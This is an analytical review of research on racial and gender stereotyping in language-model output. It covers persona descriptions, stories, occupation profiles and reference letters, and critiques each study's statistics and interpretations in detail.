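It also matches a long-standing stereotype. Americans often see Black women as tough, naturally strong and self-sacrificing, an image psychologists call the Strong Black Woman. W. W. Norton's chapter notes that this image has strengths but can keep women from looking after themselves or asking for help. Cheng and colleagues cite studies that link it to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. They add that praising people for enduring hardship can make the hardship seem normal. However, those studies are about women who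 live with the expectation, and don't show that reading a model's personas adds to it.

### Anti-stereotypes

Some of the distinguishing words contradict stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" were distinguishing words for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias may have produced such words, but they could not check this.

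They use a theory by the philosopher Paul Grice to explain why these words might still do harm. In 1975, Grice proposed that people in conversation follow certain rules, or maxims, and expect others to do the same. One of these, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant. If a manager introduces one of her accountants as honest, listeners will wonder why she brought it up, and may conclude that somebody had doubts about him. In the same way, calling only women independent may suggest that independence is unusual in a woman.

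The same remark can also support the opposite conclusion. Listeners who hear that one accountant is honest may start to doubt the others, and readers who see only women described as independent might decide that men are less independent. The conclusion they draw depends on what they already believe. Readers would also have to read enough portraits to notice that the word is missing from those of men. Cheng and colleagues did not test any readers, so the Gricean account remains a plausible hypothesis.

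Cheng and colleagues write that only nonbinary people are portrayed with words like "embrace" and "authentic", but in one of the GPT-3.5 personas in their appendix, a White man describes himself as "honest and authentic". A word on one group's list can still occur in the portraits of others. "Independent" is missing from GPT-4's list for women, so that example did not carry over to the newer model.

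### The test on stories

Many people ask chatbots for stories, but few ask for a description of an Asian woman. Cheng and colleagues therefore collected 30 stories for each of the 15 groups, using prompts such as "Write a story about a Black woman", and applied Marked Words to them.

The example stories resemble the personas. Jack, an ordinary White man, dreams of seeing the world, saves up and sets off. Delilah Washington, a Black woman, works her way up at a media company despite her colleagues' prejudice. Li Hua, an Asian woman, constantly has to prove herself at a technology firm. All three stories are sympathetic, but only Jack's plot has nothing to do with his race.

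The word counts are less conclusive. "Martial" and "arts" were significant for Asian characters, "hard", "worked" and "determined" for Latine characters, and "village" and "desert" for Middle Eastern characters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the theme of resilience persists in stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. But the only significant words for Black women were "her", "she", "black" and the name Sheila, and "determined" was among the classifier's top words for Latina and Middle Eastern women but not significant for either. Cheng and colleagues also write that the neutral words "town" and "shop" were the only significant ones for unmarked groups apart from explicit descriptors, but their table lists "town" as not significant and doesn't include "shop".

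Part of the problem is that there were only a third as many stories per group as personas from each model. Also, many of the significant words are first names, such as Nathaniel, Ryder and Takashi. A story repeats its hero's name, so a name can become significant even if it comes from just one or two stories. "Martial arts" could have got onto the list in the same way. The examples make it likely that the stereotypes carry over to stories, but the statistics add little evidence.

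### How much the prompts asked for

Someone asked to describe an Asian woman, and told nothing else about her, has little to go on except her ethnicity and gender. Grice's maxim also applies to the request, so a user who mentions a person's ethnicity presumably wants it to play some part in the answer. Some of the distinguishing words are therefore not evidence of stereotyping. Pronouns and group labels repeat the prompt, and skin colour is reasonable to include in a description of someone's appearance.

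"Blonde" and "hijab" are harder to judge. Neither word follows from the prompt, since most White people aren't blonde and many Middle Eastern women don't wear a hijab. But even if a model gave its characters these traits as often as real people have them, both words would still distinguish their groups, because blonde hair and hijabs are rarer in the other groups. To show that the models exaggerate, researchers would have to compare the share of personas that mention a hijab with the share of real women who wear one, and the word lists don't contain such shares.

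The classifiers' high accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because they could still rely on words like "blonde", which was one of the ten words that best identified GPT-3.5's White personas.

This objection applies especially to the two prompts that forbid naming the group, because the model then has to indicate the group in some other way. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the long prompt arguably encourages stereotypes. They report that the top words did not differ significantly between prompts, which is somewhat reassuring, but with only 15 personas per prompt for each group and model, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

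ChatGPT's results hint that the wording does matter. It refused most requests that used the four plainer prompts, so Cheng and colleagues analysed only its answers to the two that forbid naming the group. The words that distinguished its White personas include "golf", "finance", "camping", "midwest" and "middle-class", whereas GPT-4's words for White personas mostly describe eyes, hair and skin. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast, but a model that has to suggest Whiteness without mentioning it seems to stereotype White people too.

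The objection is much weaker against words about character. A model can fulfil a request for a Black or Latina woman without making the first resilient or the second vibrant. The prompts also named White people's race in the same way, yet pride and heritage distinguished only other groups. A White man who says he is proud of his heritage can sound like a white supremacist, so the models may have learned to avoid the phrase. That would explain the difference, but the difference would still be in the texts.

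When people in the experiment by Kambhatla and colleagues wrote as another race, their prompt also named an identity, but they used fewer of the listed words than the models did. This suggests that the prompt alone doesn't account for the models' scores. The evidence is limited, since it covers only Black and White people and relies on the list that failed for GPT-3.5.

The personas don't measure how often ordinary users would see such portraits. They probably show the models near their most stereotyped, since most requests don't state anyone's race, and names alone had weaker effects in Tan and colleagues' study of essay comments.

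The broader claims depend on interpretation. Cheng and colleagues read "petite" and "smooth" as part of an image of Asian women as docile and obedient. That reading is persuasive to someone who knows the history of the image, but a word count can't confirm it. They also write that the models make members of a group seem alike. Researchers could measure this by checking how similar the personas within each group are, but Marked Words only compares one group with another. A word can distinguish Asian women from everyone else even if four out of five Asian women's personas don't contain it.

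## Later persona studies: comparison with real self-descriptions and with job statistics

Cheng and colleagues studied models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the only human-written texts they had for comparison came from Black and White Americans. Later studies use newer models and compare the personas with other sources, such as real people's self-descriptions and official job statistics. They confirm that models often write about people differently depending on their group, but they differ on what an unbiased model would write.

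### Real people's descriptions of themselves

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared 756 self-descriptions by 126 people in the US with personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each participant answered six questions on topics such as their values, skills and average day. The models answered the same questions in the role of an imagined person of the participant's race. Three other prompts added the participant's age alone, age and gender, or a full profile with occupation, nationality and relationship status. Running all four prompts on the three models for each participant produced 1,512 personas.

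The researchers then used the log-odds method to compare each group with White people. The table shows some of the ten highest-ranked words for each group.

| Group | Personas | Self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
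| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, hope |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, southern, house, children |

"Resilience" was still among the top words for Black personas from GPT-4o and DeepSeek, though not from Gemini, whose list included "hustle" and "grinding". "Petite" and "almond-shaped" are missing, but the researchers didn't analyse women separately, and most of their questions were about how people live rather than how they look.

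Adding details to the prompt didn't remove the pattern. "Resilience" for Black personas and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") for Hispanic ones made the top ten with all four prompts. The study's preprint (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects, wrote about her five children, her volunteer work as a patient advocate and her impaired immune system. GPT-4o, given her full profile, wrote that resilience was one of her defining traits and that she had often been the only woman and person of colour in the room. The profile didn't include her children or her illness, so the model had to invent details, and it based them on her race and gender.

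The preprint also prints the prompt, which includes an instruction that makes the comparison with people less fair: "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." A model told only that its persona is Asian, and that it must show this strongly, will naturally write about being Asian. The participants received no such instruction, and they had just entered their race on the same form, so they had little reason to mention it again. The instruction doesn't explain everything, because the models also received it for White personas and wrote about hiking and honesty.

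The participants' own words also differ by group, and the Asian participants' list includes "math" and "anime", which could be taken for stereotypes of Asian Americans. Only 26 participants were Asian, so two or three of them mentioning anime might have been enough to put the word on the list. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also write that White personas contain fewer marked words than the others, but the published lists can't show this because they give ten words for every group.

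The models' personas were more positive than people's descriptions of themselves. A sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, scored both on a scale from −1 to 1. Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. The gap was 0.26 for Black people, 0.18 for White people and 0.08 for Asian people. The researchers conclude that the models' descriptions are most inflated for minorities, which fits the results for Hispanic and Black personas but not Asian ones.

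### How alike the personas are

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how similar the personas within each group are, which a list of marked words can't show. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Three of their four measures of expressiveness use this distance:

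- Semantic diversity is the average distance between all pairs of answers in a group.
- Novelty is twice the absolute difference between a group's average distance and the average for the whole collection.
- Surprisal is twice the average distance between one sentence and the next within a text.
- Complexity gives equal weight to how rare a text's words are and how far apart their meanings are.

| Measure | Personas, race only | Personas, full profile | People |
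|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 1.621 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
| Novelty | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.105 |
| Surprisal | 1.165 | 1.267 | 1.276 |
| Complexity | 1.720 | 1.717 | 0.656 |

Some of these scores are higher than the published formulas allow. Complexity can't exceed 1, and diversity can't be noticeably above 1 in a large set of texts. The researchers presumably rescaled the scores, so they are meaningful only relative to each other. The difference in surprisal between people and personas with a full profile is statistically significant but tiny.

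When the prompt gives only race, a model gets the same prompt for every Asian participant, so its personas would be expected to be less diverse than the participants, who are different people. Comparing the models' personas of different groups avoids this problem. With race-only prompts, diversity was 1.684 for White personas, 1.388 for Black, 1.190 for Hispanic, 1.110 for Asian and 1.101 for American Indian personas. The participants' scores hardly varied between groups, ranging from 1.857 to 1.974. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, and it supports Cheng and colleagues' claim that models make members of marked groups seem alike. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee, Montgomery and Lai, which found the same tendency in ChatGPT.

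The novelty scores add little to this because the formula only compares how spread out the texts are. The researchers take high novelty to mean that a model tells very different stories about different groups, but a group whose personas are nearly identical also gets a high score. The five groups' ranking by novelty is exactly the reverse of their ranking by diversity, which suggests that the two measures mostly reflect the same thing.

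Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", meaning that the models make minorities highly visible but less like real individuals. They find six kinds of harm in it:

- stereotyping, or reducing people to supposed traits of their group,
- disparagement, here in the form of stories that make hardship the normal condition of a minority,
- dehumanization, by leaving out the ordinary and contradictory parts of a life,
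- erasure of the differences within a group,
- exoticism, such as dwelling on food and music,
- poorer quality of service, because the personas of some groups are less faithful to real people.

These six are interpretations, not separate findings. Low diversity serves as evidence for four of them, and nobody measured whether the personas harmed anyone.

In 2023, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang published CoMPosT, a test meant to distinguish caricature from mere difference. A model writes as a certain person about a certain topic, for example as a Black woman about gardening. The test compares this text with one about gardening by an unspecified person and one by a Black woman without a set topic. The first text is a caricature if a classifier can tell it apart from the one by the unspecified person and its wording also leans strongly towards the one without a set topic, so that it reflects her identity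 at the expense of gardening. The researchers found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it wrote as members of political or marginalized groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. The test needs no human-written texts, but it treats the unspecified person as neutral, even if that person usually sounds like a White man.

### Who gets which job

When a prompt names a group, it is unclear how much of the stereotyping in the response comes from the prompt itself. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of people in 41 US occupations. The prompts named only the job, so the models supplied the gender and ethnicity. The researchers report over 1.5 million personas, but 10,000 per job from three models and 1,000 per job from DeepSeek come to about 1.27 million. They compared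 the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave all their personas the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of its personas and Gemini for 89%. This was usually the gender that actually holds most of the jobs. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model it was the other gender, and 20 of these reversals favoured women. Women are 23% of American chefs but were 59% to 100% of the models' chefs. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in reality.

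For race and ethnicity, the researchers calculated the average gap between the personas and the BLS figures. They also fitted a regression to estimate a slope and the gap in an occupation where the group's share is typical. A slope above 1 means that the models exaggerate the differences between occupations, for example by adding the most Hispanic workers to occupations that already have many, while a slope below 1 means that they understate the differences.

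| Group | Average gap (percentage points) | Gap at a typical occupation | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

The excess of Asian workers is concentrated in certain professions. The Asian share of biologists was 87 percentage points higher in Mistral's personas than in real life, but in a typical occupation Mistral and GPT-4 slightly under-represented Asian workers. The Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points above the real figure across the four models. Both the Asian biologists and the Hispanic housekeepers fit familiar stereotypes.

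The models left Black people out of most occupations, which flattened the differences between occupations and made the slope for Black workers seem to show less stereotyping. GPT-4 included them mainly in a few occupations, such as security guard and bus driver. All four models had nearly the same shortfall, about 11 points in a typical occupation, which is enough to remove most of a small group but only some of a large one.

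The shortfall of White workers is probably overstated. In the BLS figures, Hispanic people can be of any race, so a White Hispanic cook counts in both groups. The models could give a persona more than one label but did so less than 1% of the time. A model that labels this cook only "Hispanic" therefore lowers the White share, even if the persona otherwise describes the same person. Van der Linden and colleagues report the lack of multiple labels as a separate finding and put it at 10 to 40 points, large enough to account for much of the White gap in some occupations.

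The results for gender are less clear than those for race. In the regression for all models together, women are 6.1 points below their real share at a typical occupation. In separate regressions, they are 7 to 11 points above it for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek and 7.6 points below it for Gemini. It is safer to say that the models exaggerate the division of jobs between men and women than that they favour either sex.

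### Newer models and links between traits

An audit can also test only whether a persona's group predicts the rest of the description, without comparing personas to the real workforce. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) do this in *When LLMs Imagine People* with a method they call the Persona Brainstorm Audit. They asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and interest. They collected 10,000 profiles per model and measured how strongly each of the first four traits was linked to each of the last four.

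Their measure is Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of personas, k and r are the numbers of categories for the two traits, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the traits were unrelated. V is 0 for unrelated traits and 1 for the strongest possible link. Suppose a model writes 100 male personas, of whom 65 are engineers and 35 are nurses, and 100 female personas, of whom 35 are engineers and 65 are nurses. Then χ² is 18, and V is √(18/200), or 0.3.

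Because the same value of Cramér's V can indicate different levels of bias in tables of different sizes, Cao and colleagues rescaled it so that a score above 1 counts as very high bias. In a table with three degrees of freedom, any V above 0.29 gives a score above 1, so a score of 1 is far from a perfect association.

The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, the lowest of all the models, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Gender contributed little to this rise. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the average of the four scores that involve gender went from 0.72 to 0.73, while the scores for ethnicity rose from 0.68 to 1.06 and those for sexual orientation from 0.46 to 0.75. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, scored 0.71.

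V doesn't measure whether a link matches a stereotype. A model that made every woman an engineer and every man a nurse would get the highest possible V, even though it reversed the usual stereotypes. Cao and colleagues therefore also looked at the jobs themselves. In nearly all the models, gay, lesbian and bisexual personas clustered in creative and design work and were rarer in engineering than heterosexual ones, which fits a stereotype. But 22% of GPT-5's lesbian personas worked in IT, a higher share than among its gay personas.

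The wording of the prompt may also strengthen the links between ethnicity and jobs or hobbies. A model that has to make 20 profiles visibly diverse might give each ethnicity its own job and hobby and repeat the same combinations in the next list, even if it wouldn't make those links when asked for one person. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes didn't significantly improve any of the 16 scores, but the original prompt had already asked for diversity.

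None of these persona studies includes a Claude model or any model as recent as GPT-5.4, which Le Jeune and colleagues tested with stories.

### Abstract and concrete language

Stereotypes may also affect the wording of a description when its content stays the same. Psychologists have found that people tend to use abstract language for behaviour that fits a stereotype and concrete language for behaviour that doesn't, a pattern called linguistic expectancy bias. A speaker might say that a German "is punctual", which sounds like a permanent trait, but that an Italian "arrived at nine".

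Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for it in six Llama and Qwen models. They asked for short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who is not always on time, and a German who hates mice. The models wrote either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a socialist or a Baby Boomer. The researchers measured three things:

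- concreteness, the average rating of the words in a dictionary, from 1 for very abstract to 5 for very concrete,
- specificity, also from 1 to 5, which is higher for narrow terms such as "poodle" than for broad ones such as "animal",
- negation, the share of words like "not", which people use more when behaviour contradicts a stereotype.

The expected pattern mostly did not appear. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote as an assistant, average concreteness was 3.00 with the stereotypical trait, 3.03 with its opposite and 3.04 with an unrelated trait. For the largest Qwen model, the stereotypical texts were slightly more concrete than the others, the reverse of the prediction. Specificity barely changed, and negation was almost absent except where the prompt contained a "not". Personas also made little difference, and a model writing as a Millennial described Millennials much as the other generational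 personas did.

Sommerauer and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the models describe everybody in abstract and therefore stereotyped language. Linguistic expectancy bias is a difference between two kinds of description, and they found hardly any difference. Their human comparison texts were Reddit comments in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. These comments averaged 3.35 for concreteness, higher than the models' texts. If abstractness alone were a sign of stereotyping, the comments would count as less stereotyped than the models' texts, even though they consist of stereotypes.

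The averages also don't always show what a text is about. The researchers read 720 of the responses and noticed that resilience to hardship was a recurring theme for marginalized groups, as in the GPT-4 personas.

### Which yardstick to use

Researchers can judge a model's personas by whether they resemble real self-descriptions, match population statistics or treat groups equally. The same personas can meet one of these standards and fail another, so whether the model is biased depends partly on which standard its personas should meet.

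Across the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, American men earn more than women by a median of $7,592. In the personas from three of the four models, the median gap was zero, which treats men and women equally but doesn't match the statistics. Few people would want a storytelling program to add the pay gap, but an economist using made-up workers to test a method for studying pay would need it.

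For jobs, a model cannot both match the real statistics and show no link between gender and job as long as the real workforce is divided by gender. Suppose that 15% of engineers and 85% of nurses are women, and that a model writes equal numbers of engineer and nurse personas with the same shares of women. It matches the statistics, but Cramér's V between gender and job is 0.7, a very strong link. A model that makes half of each profession women has a V of 0, but its share of women is off by 35 percentage points in both jobs.

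Comparing personas with real self-descriptions adds another standard, realism, which can conflict with equal treatment. A model that copied the 126 participants' answers word for word would be perfectly realistic but would fail a strict test of equal treatment, because participants of different races used different words.

The right choice depends on what the personas are for. If a company uses them in place of customer interviews, they should resemble what real customers say and mention race as seldom as those customers do. If they are meant to represent a country's workforce, job statistics are a reasonable guide. Van der Linden and colleagues stress that the BLS figures describe the workforce but are not a standard of fairness, because they reflect past discrimination. Equal treatment makes most sense when a model writes about a person whose record is known, because the group's average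 then adds nothing useful.

Some results fail both of the last two standards. For example, Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, which is far above the Hispanic share of real housekeepers and ties the job almost completely to one group.

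## Reference letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca: "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model"

Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for reference letters, because the writer usually knows the applicant's record. Researchers looked for gender differences in letters by human referees long before ChatGPT, and Wan and colleagues took their measures from that work.

### Letters written by people

*Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) analysed 312 reference letters for people who got faculty posts at a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. A member of the school's hiring committee had asked Trix and Psenka whether referees wrote differently about women. The letters were for 222 men, 89 women and one couple. Men's letters were slightly longer on average (253 words against 227), and the differences in content were larger.

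| Share of letters with this feature | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doubt raiser | 24% | 12% |
| Minimal assurance only | 15% | 6% |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
| A title other than "Dr", such as "Chief Resident" | 3% | 12% |

Doubt raisers are remarks that might make a reader hesitate, such as criticism, hedges, faint praise and irrelevant details. One referee mentioned that the applicant was "quite close to my wife". A letter of minimal assurance lacks at least one basic element: a commitment from a referee who knows the applicant, something specific about her record, or an evaluation of it. The differences in doubt raisers and minimal assurance were statistically significant. But the school released only the letters for people it had hired. Trix and Psenka also couldn't tell whether the letters left out women's titles or fewer women had titles.

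Juan Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin found that referees describe men as agentic and women as communal. According to Stark (2010), they reviewed 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior faculty posts at an American university. They also link communal descriptions to less favourable hiring decisions in their abstract, which UConn's *LOR Workshop Bibliography* (2020) reprints. Wan and colleagues cite a 2021 systematic review of letters in medicine by Khan and colleagues as evidence of similar differences and of more frequent mentions of women's personal lives.

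Larger and more recent studies have found much less gender bias. In *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021) examined 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017, 1,161 for posts in particle physics at Fermilab and 1,045 for posts in social science at Cornell. Using the standard word lists, they found that referees in neither field described men as more agentic or outstanding, or women as more communal. Male physicists did use more "grindstone" words, which praise hard work rather than talent, when writing about women. Trix and Psenka had found such words in 34% of letters for women and 23% of letters for men.

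Bernstein and colleagues then looked for words that referees used more often for one gender. Two of the researchers, without knowing which gender that was, kept only the words that expressed endorsement. In physics, 9 of the 11 remaining words were more common in men's letters, while in social science 12 of 16 were more common in women's. The published p-values are 0.028 and 0.027, but these seem to be the probabilities of exactly those splits. A standard two-sided test, which also counts more lopsided splits, gives about 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence for either pattern is weak. Some of the words also go against the stereotype. "Brilliant" or a related form occurs in 8.6% of the physics letters for women and 3.4% of those for men.

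The newest study, *Evaluation of Gender Bias in Psychiatry Residency Letters of Recommendation* (Raml, Kerlek and colleagues, 2026), used software to count words in 96 categories across 975 letters for men and 764 for women. The two sets of letters differed significantly only in the categories for words that refer to men or to women. All the letters were for applicants to a single training programme in the 2023–24 season.

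These results don't necessarily conflict. Referees may have become more careful since the 1990s, and fields may differ. A word list also can't detect a remark like the one about the referee's wife, which contains no suspicious word. But the use of word lists doesn't fully explain the different results, since Madera, Hebl and Martin used them too.

None of these studies can fully separate bias from real differences between applicants, because the letters are about different people. If the men in a sample had published more, even fair referees would mention more achievements in the men's letters. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it matched prompts that contain the same record.

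### Letters from a name, an age and an occupation

Wan and colleagues started with bare requests like the ones for Kelly and Joseph. They combined the two names with five ages, from 20 to 60, and twelve occupations, such as student, chef and podcaster. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote one letter for each of the 120 combinations.

That is too little text to compare individual words, so they counted words from nine dictionaries and calculated an odds ratio for each. A ratio above 1 means the dictionary's words were more common in Joseph's letters.

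| Dictionary | Examples | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | ambitious, logic, challenge | 1.25 |
| Agentic | confident, independent, outspoken | 1.18 |
| Ability | talent, expert, skill | 1.08 |
| Leadership | lead, manage | 1.07 |
| Standout | outstanding, exceptional | 1.06 |
| Professional | career, business | 1.00 |
| Communal | warm, caring, help | 0.91 |
| Feminine | gentle, loyal, compassion | 0.85 |
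| Personal | family, home, wife | 0.84 |

All the ratios except the one for professional words are in the expected direction. But Wan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and several ratios are so close to 1 that they could easily be due to chance. For a ratio of 1.07 to be significant at the 5% level, each name's 60 letters would have to contain about 1,700 leadership words, or 28 per letter, and the leadership dictionary has only four entries. For the agentic ratio to be significant, each letter would have to contain about five words from a dictionary of ten entries, which is also unlikely. The masculine ratio is the most credible, because it requires fewer than three words per letter and that dictionary includes common words such as "individual".

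The nine ratios also overlap, because some words count in more than one category. "Confident" counts as both masculine and agentic, for example, and "warm" as both feminine and communal. And since there was only one name for each gender, ChatGPT might have been responding to something about the names Kelly and Joseph other than gender.

### Letters from biographies

People who want a usable letter normally supply some facts, so the main experiment included a biography in each prompt. Wan and colleagues took paragraphs about people's lives and careers from Wikipedia, replaced the names with random ones, and switched pronouns where necessary to make male and female versions. This produced 3,014 biographies for each gender, mostly of entertainers and writers. The prompt asked the model to write a recommendation letter as a prestigious member of the person's profession.

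ChatGPT wrote a usable letter in all 6,028 attempts. Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had built from Meta's LLaMA, wrote 4,228 usable letters, or 70%. Wan and colleagues also tried Vicuna and StableLM but dropped them because they produced usable letters only 8% and 25% of the time, respectively. Some of the failed outputs were blank, and others repeated one word over and over.

The gender swap left traces of the original people. One of Alpaca's letters recommends a male actor called Christoph Walters for his role as Shug, a female character in *The Color Purple*. Such traces probably made the letters for men and women more alike.

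#### Individual words and the WEAT

The letters now contained enough text to rank individual nouns and adjectives by odds ratio. ChatGPT's ten most distinctive adjectives for women include "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", and its ten most distinctive nouns for men include "expert" and "integrity".

Many of the other words are not evidence of stereotyping. "Actor" and "father" distinguish men, and "actress" and "mother" distinguish women, because English has separate nouns for each. "Weekly" is on ChatGPT's list for women and "orange" is on Alpaca's list for men. Plain odds ratios produce this sort of noise from rare words. "Kind" is on ChatGPT's list for men, although Wan and colleagues class it as feminine and communal in their dictionaries.

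To find out whether the lists were stereotyped overall, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. The test uses embeddings of single words and gives each word *w* an association score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in set A − average similarity of w to the words in set B

Similarity here means cosine similarity. Wan and colleagues ran the test once with female names as set A and male names as set B, and once with family words as set A and career words as set B. The score is the average *s* of the women's words minus the average *s* of the men's words, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the women's and men's words. It can range from −2 to 2. A positive score means the women's words are closer to female names, or to family words, than the men's words are.

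All eight scores were positive, ranging from 0.39 to 1.01. However, Wan and colleagues first removed every word that didn't fit one of their nine dictionary categories, which favours words with a known gender association. The original lists had only ten words each, so few can have remained. If three remained in each list, even a perfect separation would have a p-value of 0.05, because six words can be split into two lists of three in only 20 ways. Wan and colleagues call the associations significant but publish no p-values for them.

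#### Whole sentences

The best evidence in the study comes from programs that classified each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. Wan and colleagues used formality as a proxy for how professional the applicant seemed, and positivity as a proxy for how excellent. For each letter, they calculated the percentages of formal, positive and agentic sentences. They compared the letters for men and women with a t-test, in which *t* is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error.

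| Measure | ChatGPT: t | ChatGPT: p | Alpaca: t | Alpaca: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.07 | 3.04 | 0.001 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.47 | 0.07 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 8.42 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

A positive *t* means that the men's letters scored higher. Wan and colleagues call all six differences significant, but two have a p-value of 0.07 and pass only because the threshold was 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Both p-values also come from one-sided tests, which check only whether men's letters scored higher. Two-sided tests would double them to 0.14. So there is no good evidence that ChatGPT's letters were more formal for men or that Alpaca's were more positive for men.

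The gender difference in agency is very unlikely to be chance for either model, but it is small. With about 3,000 letters per gender, a *t* of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. If we picked one letter about a man and one about a woman at random, the man's would be more agentic about 58% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also print hand-picked excerpts from letters based on the same biography. In one pair, ChatGPT praised a woman for her kindness and willingness to help others, and a man for his experience in the food industry.

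#### Can the agency classifier be trusted?

No program for recognising agentic language existed, so Wan and colleagues trained one. They had ChatGPT write an agentic and a communal version of each of several hundred biographies, then used these to train BERT, an older language model, to tell the two apart. It correctly classified about 90% of biographies outside its training data.

ChatGPT had written those test biographies too, so the 90% shows only that the classifier had learned what ChatGPT treats as agentic, which may differ from what a human reader would call agentic. The classifier was also trained on biographies but then used on single sentences. Wan and Chang (2024) later tested it in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* on sentences whose labels people had checked, and it was right only 66% of the time.

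However, random errors can't explain the result. If the classifier mislabels sentences about men and women equally often, its errors make the measured gap smaller. Only errors that depend on gender could create a gap, for example if the word "she" made the classifier more likely to call a sentence communal. That is unlikely, because each training biography had both an agentic and a communal version. Swapping the pronouns in the finished letters and classifying them again would test this.

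Wan and Chang trained a better classifier and applied it to the biography-based letters. It labelled 57.5% of the sentences about men as agentic, compared with 55.2% of those about women. One of ChatGPT's published letters has 14 sentences. At that length, men would get about one more agentic sentence than women in every three letters.

### Invented content

When a model turns a biography into a reference letter, it also adds details that aren't in the biography. Wan and colleagues asked whether these invented details were more biased than the letters as a whole.

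Wan and colleagues identified the invented parts using textual entailment. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. A program compared each sentence of a letter with the whole biography, and they counted every sentence that the biography did not entail as invented. This method finds real inventions, but it can also flag sentences like "I highly recommend her", which belong in any reference letter.

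They then tested whether the invented sentences in men's letters were more formal, positive or agentic than the full letters, and whether those in women's letters were less so. Six of the twelve tests were significant, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the models spread and even amplify gender bias when they invent things.

The other six tests contradict this conclusion. Their p-values are 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means a clear difference in the opposite direction. For example, ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than its full letters about women, and the p-value of 1.00 for men shows that the invented sentences about men were less agentic too. The same is true of every measure.

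| Invented sentences compared with full letters | ChatGPT, women | ChatGPT, men | Alpaca, women | Alpaca, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Positivity | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Agency | lower | lower | lower | lower |

A simple explanation for the lower agency is that the biographies are full of roles, awards and other achievements, and the models fill in the rest with remarks about how pleasant the person is to work with. The models may still invent different things about men and women, but researchers would have to compare the invented sentences about women directly with those about men to show this.

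The definitions also make a finding of bias hard to avoid. Wan and colleagues call it bias propagation if the invented sentences don't differ significantly from the full letter, and bias amplification if they differ in the expected direction. Only a difference in the opposite direction counts as neither.

### Race and gender together

Wan and Chang extended the study to race, two other kinds of text, and newer models (a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). They used 2,400 prompts for reference letters, 2,400 for biographies and 600 for reviews of professors. The prompts stated the person's race and gender and included a matching name, but gave no information about the person's record. For example, one prompt was for a letter for Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef.

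To train the new classifier, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in an agentic and a communal version. Two native English speakers then labelled them independently. After removing ambiguous cases, Wan and Chang had 3,724 sentences. The classifier was right on 91.7% of the sentences set aside for testing, but its accuracy on real letters is probably lower. It has no neutral category, so it must label even "I have known Keisha for three years" as agentic or communal.

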